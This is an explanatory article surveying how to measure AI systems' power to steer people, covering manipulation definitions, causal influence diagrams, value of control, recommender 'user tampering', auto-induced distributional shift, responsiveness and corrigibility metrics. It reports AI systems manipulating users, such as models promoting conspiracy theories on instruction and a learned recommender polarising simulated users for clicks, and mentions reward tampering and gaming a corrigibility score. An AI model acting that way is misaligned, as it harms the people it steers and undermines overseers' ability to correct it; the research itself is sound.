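# Measuring how far AI systems can steer people: control, responsiveness and the choice of baseline

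## Steering, influence and manipulation: the terms and a worked example

AI systems that talk to people or rank what they see change some of what those people believe, want and do. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure this influence. Some measure how far a system could steer a person. Others measure what the system would gain by steering them, or how the person differs from how they would have been without the system.

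*Steering power* is how far a system can move a person's choices, beliefs or preferences by choosing among its possible outputs. It is a capability, and a good doctor has a lot of it. *Manipulation* is influence that works in an objectionable way. There is no agreement on what turns steering into manipulation. Some definitions are based on intent, others on covertness or harm.

Manipulation is hard to measure because informing people and deceiving them both change what they do. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz with two options per question. Some of them chatted during the quiz with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, which the researchers had told to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. On average, these participants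 chose the answer it argued for 88.6% of the time when that answer was right and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong.

Part of that gap has nothing to do with persuasion. Someone who already knows the right answer counts as complying with a truthful message even though it didn't change their answer. If 70% of people would get a question right on their own, then 70% would seem to comply with a truthful message even if nobody read it, and 30% would seem to comply with a deceptive one. Liu and colleagues had another group take the quiz alone, which makes it possible to separate the effect of persuasion from what people would have answered anyway.

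Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instead studied people with no firm view. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had almost no safeguards. On a scale of 0 to 100, belief fell by 12.1 points when the model argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The difference in size between these changes was not statistically significant. A measure of only how far people moved would therefore give about the same result for both, although the theories were overwhelmingly false.

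Checking the model's statements for accuracy helps only to a limited extent, because suggestive facts can mislead when they are presented without their context. In another experiment, Costello and colleagues told ordinary GPT-4o to use only true claims. The instruction cut the share of plainly false claims in its arguments for conspiracies from 22.8% to 5.9% and reduced its effect on belief by roughly two thirds, but belief still rose by 4.6 points.

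### Capability, disposition and incentive

Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, treats influence as a set of capabilities, namely deception, persuasion and relationship-seeking. This is a natural way to describe what a system could do to people, but what it does in practice can differ, as the newer models tested by Costello and colleagues show. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to do so in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 23.2 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, given the same instruction, tried in 21.4% of conversations. It mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. GPT-5.2 was evidently capable of changing minds, but was disposed to change them in the opposite direction from the one it was instructed to.

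For trials of this kind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines *efficacy* as how much a system's outputs change people and *propensity* as how often the system uses manipulative techniques. The study found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy.

A system has an incentive to influence someone when doing so would raise its own reward. It may still lack the power to do so, for example because nobody listens to it, and a system that has the power may have no incentive to use it because its reward is the same whatever people do. Having the incentive or the power does not mean that the system has wronged anyone.

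### Four axes of manipulation

Carroll, Ashton and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed existing definitions of manipulation and grouped the disagreements between them into four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They focused on systems that manipulate even though no designer meant them to.

The **incentives** axis concerns whether influencing people would increase the reward, or reduce the loss, that the system receives in training. A recommender that maximises watch time, for example, has an incentive to get a user started on a ten-part series, because people dislike abandoning what they have begun, whether or not they enjoy it. Analysts usually look for incentives with a *causal diagram*, in which an arrow runs from each variable to whatever it directly affects. They include the system's decision and its reward, then look for a path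 from the decision to the reward that runs through the user's opinions or behaviour. Such a path marks an *instrumental control incentive*, because influencing the user can increase the system's reward.

The analysis depends on which variables the analyst includes in the diagram, and Carroll and colleagues concede that the right choice is often unclear. An incentive also doesn't guarantee the behaviour, since a partly trained system may never have discovered the method. The strength of the incentive depends on how much the system can affect people. A system that can change people easily will often gain from doing so, because its reward usually depends on what they do, but a system that barely affects anyone gains little by trying.

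**Intent** is meant to pick out the systems that reliably follow their incentives. Carroll and colleagues define a system as intending a behaviour if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition does not require a theory of machine minds, so even a lookup table could qualify if its entries matched the outputs of an optimal planner.

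How to test whether a system intends to influence people is an open problem. Ashton borrowed four conditions from criminal law: the system had alternatives, it can observe whether the result occurs, it foresees that its action will cause the result, and the result benefits it. An outsider can check the first two fairly easily. Foresight and benefit are harder to establish without access to what the system optimises and how it models the world. Another approach is to change how the system's outputs affect people and see how its *policy*, the rule by which it picks an output in each situation, responds. If the policy shifts in a way that maintains the influence, planning is a reasonable explanation.

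**Covertness** is the degree to which a person is unaware of the specific ways a system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues use it to distinguish manipulation from persuasion, because the target of persuasion generally knows what is happening. Someone who doesn't know can't consent or resist. Asking people whether they noticed may not measure covertness accurately, since they may be wrong about how the system works and the question itself may prompt a yes. Even the engineers of a large recommender may not know how it works.

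The last ingredient, **harm**, is the most awkward. Under the operational definition that Carroll and colleagues take up, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. Judging harm therefore requires a *baseline*, an alternative course of events with which to compare her actual beliefs, wants or choices. Any claim that a system changed someone requires one too. Judging harm also requires a view of what "better off" means, and for political opinions any such view will be contentious. Some influence that bypasses deliberation seems to do good. For example, organ donor registrations rise greatly when a country makes donation the default.

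Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. On their account, manipulation always does *process harm*, because it undermines the person's own deliberation, but it does *outcome harm* only if it succeeds and the change is against her interests. Another option is to leave harm out of the definition and count all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues see the appeal of this where the stakes are high, but the definition would also cover a tutoring program that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn more, because the program's purpose is to change what pupils believe.

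An earlier version of the paper combined the axes other than harm into a tentative definition, under which a system manipulates when it intentionally and covertly behaves as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a person or another agent. The words "as if" are meant to include systems with no training objective, but they include too much, because every behaviour is optimal for *some* objective, such as one that gives a score of 1 to whatever the system did and 0 to everything else. The paper's suggested fix is to allow only objectives that describe the behaviour more compactly than a plain list of it would. A lookup table that covertly influences everyone who interacts with it, across many settings, then counts as manipulative, but one that influences a single person in a single setting and otherwise acts at random probably does not.

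The published version keeps the axes but offers no single definition. By then, *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) had applied the tentative definition to the phrase "purposefully manipulative techniques" in European legislation.

Other accounts define manipulation differently. In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) call a system's message manipulative if the person responds in a way that benefits the system, and does so because the message bypassed her reasoning, gave her a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or pressured her by attaching a negative consequence to refusal. Their definition does not require intent. They admit that it may be too broad, since graphic pictures of diseased lungs or a good joke might qualify, but they accept this because, for safety, they would rather know about all such cases. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines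 AI manipulation as covert steering toward an objective that the user cannot see. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) also treats manipulation as hidden influence, but it also discusses the philosopher Michael Klenk's account, in which a manipulator is someone who does not care whether his method reveals any reasons the other person may have.

### A choice between two plans

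A small example lets us compare measures on the same numbers. A person must choose between plans A and B, which could be phone contracts or pension funds. Only one plan suits her, and each has probability 1/2 of being that plan. Before she chooses, an assistant does one of four things.

If it stays silent, she picks the plan that suits her with probability 0.7. If it gives her a balanced comparison, that probability rises to 0.9. If it pitches plan A, she picks A with probability 0.9 *whichever plan suits her*. Pitching plan B makes her equally likely to pick B, again whichever plan suits her.

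| What the assistant does | Probability she picks A, if A suits her | Probability she picks A, if B suits her | Overall share picking A | Share who get the plan that suits them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Gives a balanced comparison | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Pitches A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Pitches B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The two kinds of person are equally common, so the overall share picking A is the average of the two columns before it. For the comparison, that average is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, the same as under silence. An analyst with only sales figures would conclude that the comparison has no effect.

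The comparison changes many people's choices. Suppose there are 1,000 people, 500 better suited to A and 500 to B. If the AI system stays silent, 350 of the people A suits pick A, and so do 150 of those B suits. After the comparison, the figures are 450 and 50. At least 100 people have switched from B to A and at least 100 from A to B, but the total picking A is still 500.

The table shows only the minimum number of people who choose differently because of the comparison. A *potential outcome* is what a person would do under a given message, whether or not she receives it. Everyone in the example has four potential outcomes, and nobody observes more than one per person. The same frequencies in the table could therefore arise in different ways. If the comparison only corrects mistakes, exactly 200 people choose differently because of it. But it might also confuse some people who would have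 chosen well on their own. If everyone who chooses badly after the comparison would have chosen well under silence, 400 people choose differently, 300 for the better and 100 for the worse.

The first column of probabilities contains a worse ambiguity. For a person whom A suits, the comparison and the pitch for A both raise the probability from 0.7 to 0.9, so her behaviour alone doesn't show which one she received. The effects differ only for people whom B suits. The comparison moves them toward B, while the pitch moves them toward A.

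Even that difference disappears if the assistant can tell which plan suits each person and pitches that plan to them. People whom A suits then pick A with probability 0.9, and people whom B suits pick it with probability 0.1, the same probabilities as in the row for the balanced comparison. But their choices now depend on the assistant's pitch rather than on their own needs. If the assistant swapped the pitches, nine people in ten would end up with the wrong plan. To detect this, one has to consider what people would choose after messages that the assistant never sends.

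One more tool is useful for tables like this. The *mutual information* between two variables is the average amount, in bits, that one learns about either of them by observing the other. For variables $X$ and $Y$ it is

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{x,y}p(x,y)\,\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)},$$

which comes to zero when the two are independent, and to one bit when $X$ completely settles an evenly balanced choice between two options.

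These probabilities are not enough to tell whether the pitch for A is manipulation. A pitch that moves people this strongly might consist of lies, true but one-sided facts, or an appeal to fear by an assistant that openly admits to earning a commission. The appeal to fear would not count as manipulation under a definition that requires a hidden objective. It could still count under the definition from Kenton and colleagues, since the sale benefits the assistant and fear can keep people from deliberating, and it would probably count under Klenk's account too.

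Without a commission, the assistant in the example has nothing to gain from any particular choice. If it were paid for each sale of plan A and maximised its payments, it would pitch A to everyone, including the half whom B would suit better.

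## Value of control: what a system stands to gain by steering a person

An assistant on commission gains when a customer changes her mind in favour of plan A. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, can quantify gains like this. It compares what a decision-maker can achieve with their ordinary options to what they could achieve if they could also set a variable they don't normally control, such as a rival's price. The difference is the *value of control* of that variable.

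*Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2010) describes the value of control as the most that a decision-maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control a variable for her. Ross Shachter introduced the idea in 1986. Ronald Howard had defined its counterpart, the value of information, in 1966 as what a decision-maker would gain from learning a variable's value before she chooses. James Matheson analyzed both in 1990 using influence diagrams, which are charts of a decision problem.

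These analysts wanted to help people make better decisions. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) used the same tools to predict what a machine learning system would try to observe or influence if it maximised its objective. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) objected to part of that analysis and proposed a narrower kind of incentive. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) merged the two papers.

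### Causal influence diagrams

A *causal influence diagram* is a causal diagram in which no chain of arrows leads back to its start. A decision node stands for the system's choice, a utility node stands for a payoff, and structure nodes stand for all other variables. Arrows into the decision node, unlike the others, show what information the system has when it chooses.

The running example in the 2021 paper is a system that picks posts for a user and earns a reward for each click. It chooses posts using a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks directly, since some attract more clicks than others, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions, which affect what she clicks.

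The diagram shows only which variables affect which. To calculate anything, one needs a function for each variable other than the decision, which gives its value from the variables that point to it and some random noise. A policy $\pi$ supplies the missing function for the decision. If $\mathcal U$ is the total payoff, then $\mathbb E_\pi[\mathcal U]$ is its expected value under $\pi$, and an optimal policy makes that value as large as possible. The value of control of a variable $X$ is

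$$\mathrm{VoC}(X)=\max_{\pi,\,g^X}\mathbb E_\pi[\mathcal U_{g^X}]-\max_{\pi}\mathbb E_\pi[\mathcal U].$$

The first term is the most the system could earn if it could choose its outputs and also replace the function for $X$ with any other function $g^X$ of the same inputs. The second is the most it can earn through its outputs alone. The difference can't be negative, because the system could always leave the function unchanged. Everitt and colleagues' definition covers only whether the difference is positive. Its size is the wizard's fee, at least for a decision-maker who cares only about expected payoff.

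The arrows alone are often enough to show that the value of control is zero. To check, we remove every information arrow that an optimal policy could do without, then look for a directed path from $X$ to a payoff. If there is none, controlling $X$ has zero value whatever the functions are. If a path remains, control has positive value under at least one choice of functions, though not necessarily the true one.

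The 2019 paper illustrates why the first step matters with a system that recommends a daily calorie intake after seeing a step count and an estimate of walking distance calculated from that count. The estimate adds no information to the count, so the first step removes its arrow, and controlling it has no value. Controlling the step count can be valuable, but only because the system could make the count more accurate and so give better advice. Value of control therefore includes gains from knowing more about a person as well as gains from changing them.

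In the diagram for posts and clicks, every variable other than the decision has a path to clicks, so control over any of them could be valuable to the system. This includes the opinions the user held before the system showed her anything, even though no post can change them.

### The instrumental control incentive

Carey and colleagues thought that a prediction of behaviour should leave out variables that a system would benefit from controlling but cannot influence. Their example was a chess program, which would always benefit from its opponent's immediate resignation. The value of controlling the resignation is positive even if no move could cause it, so it is little help in predicting which move the program will play.

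The 2021 paper defines an instrumental control incentive by counting only what the system's own decision can influence, and only the part of the payoff that runs through the variable in question. The definition uses a *nested counterfactual*, a hypothetical with a second hypothetical inside it. Suppose a system shows a user a political post when it could have shown an apolitical one. We first work out what her opinion would have been after the apolitical post. We then work out how often she would click if she held that opinion but saw the political post anyway. Any difference from her actual clicks must come from the change in her opinion, because the post is the same in both cases.

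In symbols, $X_d$ is the value that $X$ would take if the system's output were $d$, and $\mathcal U_{X_d}$ is the payoff if $X$ took that value while the actual output stayed in place. In the version that Carey and colleagues give, there is an incentive on $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, one can find a situation $s$ (what the system observes before it decides) that has positive probability, and some other output $d$, for which the expected difference between the two payoffs is not zero:

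$$\mathbb E_{\pi^*}\big[\,\mathcal U-\mathcal U_{X_d}\;\big|\;s\,\big]\neq 0.$$

The 2021 paper keeps this condition but states it for one given situation, and does not spell out where $d$ comes from.

The incentive is possible exactly when the diagram has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a payoff. In the diagram for posts and clicks, only the clicks and the user's influenced opinions lie on such a path, so the system has no such incentive for her original opinions. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a system might act on the remaining incentive by choosing posts that provoke strong emotions, because a more emotional user's clicks may be easier to predict and such posts could therefore earn more clicks.

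### The assistant on commission

Suppose the assistant from the example of the two plans gets a reward of 1 whenever the person picks plan A. It does best by pitching A to everyone, which earns 0.9 on average, compared with 0.5 for staying silent or giving the balanced comparison. If the assistant could set the person's choice directly, it would earn 1, so the value of control over that choice is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

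We can measure the instrumental control incentive using silence as the alternative output. If the person chose as she would have after silence, the assistant's expected value would be 0.5. Its actual expected value is 0.9, so steering her is worth 0.4 to the assistant.

The nested counterfactual makes no difference here, because the assistant's pay depends only on the customer's choice. It would matter if the assistant also received a fee of 0.2 for each pitch for A, whatever the customer then did. The assistant would then earn 0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1 by pitching A and 0.5 by staying silent, a gap of 0.6. If it pitched A but the customer chose as she would have after silence, it would earn 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The pitch's effect on her choice therefore accounts for 1.1 − 0.7 = 0.4 of the gap, and the fee accounts for the remaining 0.2.

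If the assistant receives the fee but no commission, and still pitches A to everyone, the share of people who pick A still rises from 50% to 90%. Yet the assistant has no instrumental control incentive on their choices, because its pay is the same whatever they pick. The definition deliberately excludes such side effects. That makes sense if the aim is to find out what a system is optimising for, but customers end up with the same plans with or without the commission.

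The value of control of 0.1 looks small for an assistant that gets nine people in ten to buy what it is selling. It is small *because* the assistant steers so well. Give it a weaker pitch, one that leads only 60% of people to pick A, and the value of control rises to 0.4 while the gain over silence falls to 0.1. Give it a pitch that never fails, and the value of control is 0 while the gain over silence is 0.5. The two numbers always add up to 0.5, since full control pays 1 and silence pays 0.5 however skilled the assistant is:

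$$\underbrace{(1-\text{best payoff})}_{\text{value of control}}+\underbrace{(\text{best payoff}-0.5)}_{\text{gain over silence}}=0.5.$$

Value of control measures what a system would gain from control it still lacks. A system can score low because it already has that control, so the measure is a poor guide to steering power. It is more useful as a warning, because real systems sometimes find routes to their payoff that the diagram left out. The 2019 paper gives the example of *Super Mario*, where the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code. A system in training could in principle use this to rewrite its own reward. A high value of control identifies a variable that a system would have reason to influence if it found a way, so designers can protect that variable in advance.

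The gain of 0.4 is closer to what one would want from a measure of steering, but it depends on the choice of silence as the alternative. Other choices give other sizes:

| Alternative to pitching A | Gain if A suits her | Gain if B suits her | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Balanced comparison | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Pitching B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The assistant gains 0.8 more from the pitch than from an honest comparison when B suits the person, and nothing more when A does. The average gain is the same as when the baseline is silence, so the average alone doesn't show this difference.

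The formal definition avoids this problem because it requires only that *some* alternative output makes a difference, so it can establish only whether an incentive exists. Measuring the size of an incentive requires choosing a specific alternative as the baseline, and nothing in the diagram favours silence over the comparison. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their graphical results do not help compare the strength of different incentives.

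All these figures are also in units of the assistant's pay, so raising the commission from 1 to 10 would multiply them all by ten without changing what any customer does.

An assistant that serves its customers well can have the same value of control as the assistant on commission. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 whenever the customer gets the plan that suits her. Its best option is the balanced comparison, which gives an average reward of 0.9. Silence would give 0.7 and full control over her choice would give 1, so the value of control is 0.1 and the incentive to influence her choice, measured against silence, is 0.2. Carey and colleagues give a similar case of a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test and decides whether to put a lecture online. She has an incentive to influence attendance, and few people would object to that.

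Incentives of this kind can also arise unintentionally. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues describe a question-answering system that is rewarded only for correct answers. Because people read the answers and act on them, the system can gain by influencing the events it is supposed to predict. For example, a forecast that a company will go bankrupt can frighten its investors and cause the bankruptcy.

### Recommenders trained by reinforcement learning

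Researchers first applied this analysis to people's opinions with recommenders in mind, especially those trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had argued that such a recommender would change users to make their clicks more predictable.

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) drew the diagram for a recommender that acts repeatedly. In the first, naive version, the recommender receives a record of the user's recent clicks, recommends an item, and gets a reward that depends on how the record changes. This version leaves out the user's interests, which they illustrate with two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while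 Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics next.

The diagram therefore needs a variable for preferences that the record doesn't capture. With that variable included, a path runs from a recommendation to the user's later preferences, then to her later clicks, and then to the reward. That path makes an instrumental control incentive on her preferences possible. The naive diagram has no such path, although it describes the same recommender.

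Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term *user tampering* for a recommender that manipulates a user's opinions to increase her long-term engagement. User tampering is "learnable" if the recommender can influence her preferences and would increase its reward by doing so. A recommender "exploits" user tampering if its learned policy differs, in any situation, from the policy that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on later preferences. This baseline is unusual because it changes how people respond to recommendations rather than what the system does.

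They tested the idea on five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. The recommender made 30 recommendations in a row to one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward for every click. The strongly left-wing user, for instance, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. In the simulation, posts from the opposing side gradually made a partisan user more likely to click on posts from her own side, up to a 75% chance. Some research on social media had found that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

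The recommender used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run reward of each action in each situation. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it tested left-wing users' reactions to centrist and left-wing posts. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed them mostly left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it showed the centrist, whom it could not polarise, the kind of posts he already liked. The same pattern appeared with users who were not part of its training. If posts had not changed users' preferences, showing them posts from the opposing side would only have lost clicks.

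How much the recommender gained by polarising people is less clear. Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a crude policy that recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. It received about as much reward as the polarising policy, so the incentive to polarise was close to zero when measured against it. They find this more concerning, because training repeatedly settled on the polarising policy although a similar reward was available without it. But the crude policy's random stage also showed people some posts from the opposing side, so it must have polarised them a little as well.

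The experiment shows that an ordinary learning algorithm can find and use a way of changing people when one exists. It leaves open whether real users can be changed in this way, because the researchers built the polarising effect into the simulation. They also used a simple form of Q-learning, which provably converges on the best policy, rather than the neural networks that large platforms use.

### Short-sighted systems

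A polarising strategy increases reward only later, so training the system to maximise only its next reward might prevent it. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether this works in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when an algorithm changes the data it will later receive. For example, a recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by improving its predictions, but also by making its users more predictable or driving away the ones who are hard to predict.

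Krueger and colleagues distinguish three conditions that people often confuse when discussing incentives. An incentive is *present* if the behaviour would improve the system's score. It is *revealed* if the system would learn the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. It is *pursued* if the system adopts the behaviour. A causal influence diagram can show at most that an incentive is present.

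One test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A program that maximizes only the current round's reward should therefore defect every time, and with plain training the programs almost always did.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The rewards stayed the same, but with large populations the programs often learned to cooperate. Selection can produce this because a copy that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it tends to score better when the copies are compared and is more likely to be duplicated. Q-learning also led to unwanted cooperation without a population.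 In three of five runs, the program kept cooperating around 80 to 90% of the time, even though it gave no weight to future rewards.

An experiment with a simulated news service had a similar result. Showing a user an article always increased the user's interest in its topic, and users whose interests the service met came back more often. Users' interests were therefore certain to change, and the experiment measured how much the training method added to that change. Across 20 pairs of runs, population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner and changed users' interests faster and further. Accuracy alone does not explain this, because when the two methods were compared at the same accuracy, population-based training caused larger shifts than plain training above about 60% accuracy and smaller shifts below it.

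One remedy was to move each program from one copy of the environment to another, so that it never benefited from changes it had made itself. This worked in the simple tests but did not work well in the news service. No one could have foreseen the problem from a causal influence diagram of the service, because the diagram would look the same under both training methods.

### Limits of the diagrams

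A diagram may also suggest an incentive that doesn't exist. An arrow from posts to opinions means only that posts *can* affect opinions. If the effect is zero, or makes no difference to clicks, the diagram still shows the path even though there is no incentive. The definitions also assume optimal policies, and no trained system is perfectly optimal. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that systems approach optimal behaviour as they become more capable, so optimal behaviour gives a clue to what those systems are working towards.

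The formal results apply to a single decision, but they also cover a system that acts repeatedly if an analyst treats the choice of its whole policy as that decision. To apply them, the analyst must also know what causes what. This is easier to know for what engineers design, such as what the system observes and what earns it a reward, than for the effect of a post on someone's opinions, which is usually the part in dispute.

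A system with no incentive to change a user's opinions may still change them. Designers can remove that incentive by rewarding the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from her original opinions. But Carey and colleagues warn that having no incentive to control one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a stand-in for it. Suppose a platform rewards its recommender for reading time, and angry people read for longer. If people's political opinions have no effect on reading time, the recommender has no incentive to change those opinions. But it has an incentive to make people angry, and the posts that do so may well change their opinions too.

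## Responsiveness: whether a person's choices still follow her own preferences

An assistant that earns the same whatever its customers choose may still leave half of them with the wrong plan, so its incentives don't show whether a customer chose for herself. Another approach is to check whether she would have chosen differently if she had wanted something else.

The idea comes from a reader's comment on *Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, an essay by Stuart Armstrong, who developed its argument with Rebecca Gorman. The essay is about Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 chose not to pass on a satellite warning of five incoming nuclear missiles. Suppose Petrov would have decided differently if he had eaten eggs that morning instead of porridge, and an AI butler knew this. Whatever the butler serves him, even nothing, may affect his decision. Armstrong thinks it would be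 foolish to keep the butler ignorant. He wants it to know how breakfast affects the decision but to ignore that effect when choosing the breakfast.

One reader objected that anything an AI does will influence the people around it, so somebody has to decide which changes in their behaviour matter. Another replied that if you ask an AI to help you choose shoes, and you would have ended up with blue ones whatever kind you wanted at the start, the AI is probably manipulating you. An AI that doesn't manipulate would add to your knowledge and let your choice depend on your preferences.

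### Two ways to measure it

To apply the test to the example of the two plans, assume that each person prefers the plan that suits her. The simplest measure of responsiveness is the difference that her preference makes to the probability that she picks plan A:

$$R=P(\text{picks A}\mid\text{prefers A})-P(\text{picks A}\mid\text{prefers B}).$$

It is 1 if everyone picks the plan she prefers, 0 if preferences make no difference, and −1 if everyone picks the other plan.

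The alternative measure of responsiveness is the mutual information between a person's preference and her choice. If the assistant stays silent, choices split evenly overall, so there is one bit of uncertainty. Once we know a person's preference, the odds are 70 to 30, which leaves 0.88 bits. Her preference therefore accounts for the other 0.12 bits.

| What the assistant does | Difference in probability | Mutual information (bits) |
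|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Gives a balanced comparison | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Pitches A to everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Pitches B to everyone | 0 | 0 |
| Pitches to each person the plan she doesn't want | −0.8 | 0.53 |

The last row shows the main weakness of mutual information. An assistant that talks nine people in ten out of what they want gets the same score as one that helps nine in ten get it, because you could guess a person's preference from her choice equally well in both cases. Mutual information also depends on how common each preference is. If 90% of people preferred A, the figure for the balanced comparison would fall from 0.53 to 0.21 bits, even though each person's choice would depend on her preference just as much as before. The advantage of mutual information is that it works for any number of options and preferences.

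Neither number measures steering power. A weak pitch that gets 60% of people to pick A, whatever they prefer, has a responsiveness of zero, and so does the strong pitch that gets 90%. Advice so confusing that people choose at random would also score zero, although it steers nobody towards either plan. The test with the shoes is narrower because it also requires the person to end up with one particular choice.

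Responsiveness also depends on whether we hold the assistant's policy or its message fixed. Take the assistant that pitches each person the plan that suits her. With its policy fixed, it would have pitched the opposite plan to a customer with the opposite preference, so responsiveness is 0.8. With its message fixed, she would have heard the same pitch whatever her preference, and responsiveness is zero. Holding the message fixed shows how much she relies on the assistant, but it would also count against an honest adviser whom she trusts.

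Responsiveness compares the choices a person would make under different preferences, so one can calculate it without a baseline in which the assistant does nothing. Blaming the assistant for a low score does require a baseline. A customer who would have picked at random anyway has lost no responsiveness, while the customers in the example drop from 0.4 when the assistant is silent to zero when it makes a pitch.

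### Other meanings of the word

In decision analysis, a variable is responsive to a decision if the decision affects it. The customer's choice is very responsive to the assistant's pitch in that sense, which is nearly the opposite of how this section uses the word.

Everitt and colleagues define a *response incentive*, which concerns what the system's own decision depends on. A policy responds to a variable $X$ if fixing $X$ at some value $x$ would change the system's decision $D$ for some setting $\varepsilon$ of the random noise, that is, if $D_x(\varepsilon)\neq D(\varepsilon)$. There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy responds to $X$.

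Their example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. Race affects which school a student attends, and the school affects her grades, but gender has no effect on grades. An optimal predictor may therefore respond to race through the school, even though race is not one of its inputs, and it has no incentive to respond to gender. If the university removes school from the inputs, the predictor can no longer respond to race. The test for a possible response incentive is the same as the test for value of control, except that the path must lead from the variable to the decision instead of to a payoff.

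A person's choice can follow her preferences even when the system has no incentive to respond to them. Suppose the assistant can see which plan each customer prefers, and earns a reward whenever she gets it. Giving everyone the comparison works as well as pitching each customer her preferred plan, since both succeed 90% of the time. One optimal policy therefore doesn't depend on the customer's preference, so there is no response incentive. Yet her choice has a responsiveness of 0.8 under either policy.

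### Correcting an AI system

People usually make choices to get the outcomes they want, so several researchers have measured how much outcomes depend on what a person does or wants.

Alex Turner was interested in *corrigibility*, roughly an AI system's openness to correction by people. In *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, which he drafted in 2020 and published in 2021, he measured it by the number of different ways in which a person could change the system's policy. If $\pi^H_t$ is the person's policy now and $\pi^{AI}_n$ is the system's policy at a later time $n$, the measure is

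$$\max_{p}\; I\big(\pi^H_t;\,\pi^{AI}_n\big),$$

given the current situation and the system's current policy. The maximum is over all probability distributions $p$ on the policies that the person is capable of following. Someone who can reliably install any of eight policies has three bits of this kind of control. If the system talks her into installing the same policy whatever she had intended, she has none, just like the buyer who always leaves with blue shoes.

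Because the measure takes a maximum, it depends on what a person *could* do, however unlikely she is to do it. In Turner's toy example, a person and an AI choose whether to paint a room red or blue. Forcing a colour reduces the AI's corrigibility to its minimum, and manipulating her reduces it in proportion to how often the manipulation works. Persuasion doesn't reduce it, because she could ignore the persuasion if she tried. But Turner stipulates that manipulation overrides her and persuasion doesn't, so the example can't help classify a real conversation.

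The same maximum creates loopholes for a system that optimises its score. In comments on the post, tailcalled pointed out that such a system could let people rewrite how it would behave in situations that will never arise, or offer them enormous influence on terms nobody would accept, such as entering a torture chamber first. A system that did the opposite of every instruction would also get the highest possible score, as Turner had acknowledged. Turner replied to tailcalled that he was describing one "shard" of corrigibility, not proposing how to build a corrigible system.

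### Empowerment and bystanders

Turner's definition borrows from *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can transmit to the future state of its surroundings. When the agent is a person, this measures her influence on the world, whereas a measure of steering power needs to capture the system's influence on her.

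*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens to bystanders when an AI assistant helps somebody else. It measures empowerment without the maximum, as the mutual information between a person's next few actions and the state that follows. An assistant *disempowers* a bystander if her total empowerment over the episode is lower than it would be with a reference assistant.

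In their simulations, a user and a bystander walked around a five-by-five grid towards their own goals while an assistant moved boxes to help the user. The researchers generated 100 random layouts for each of four sets of abilities. They trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help the user reach it. The reference assistant acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

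| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Helps with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

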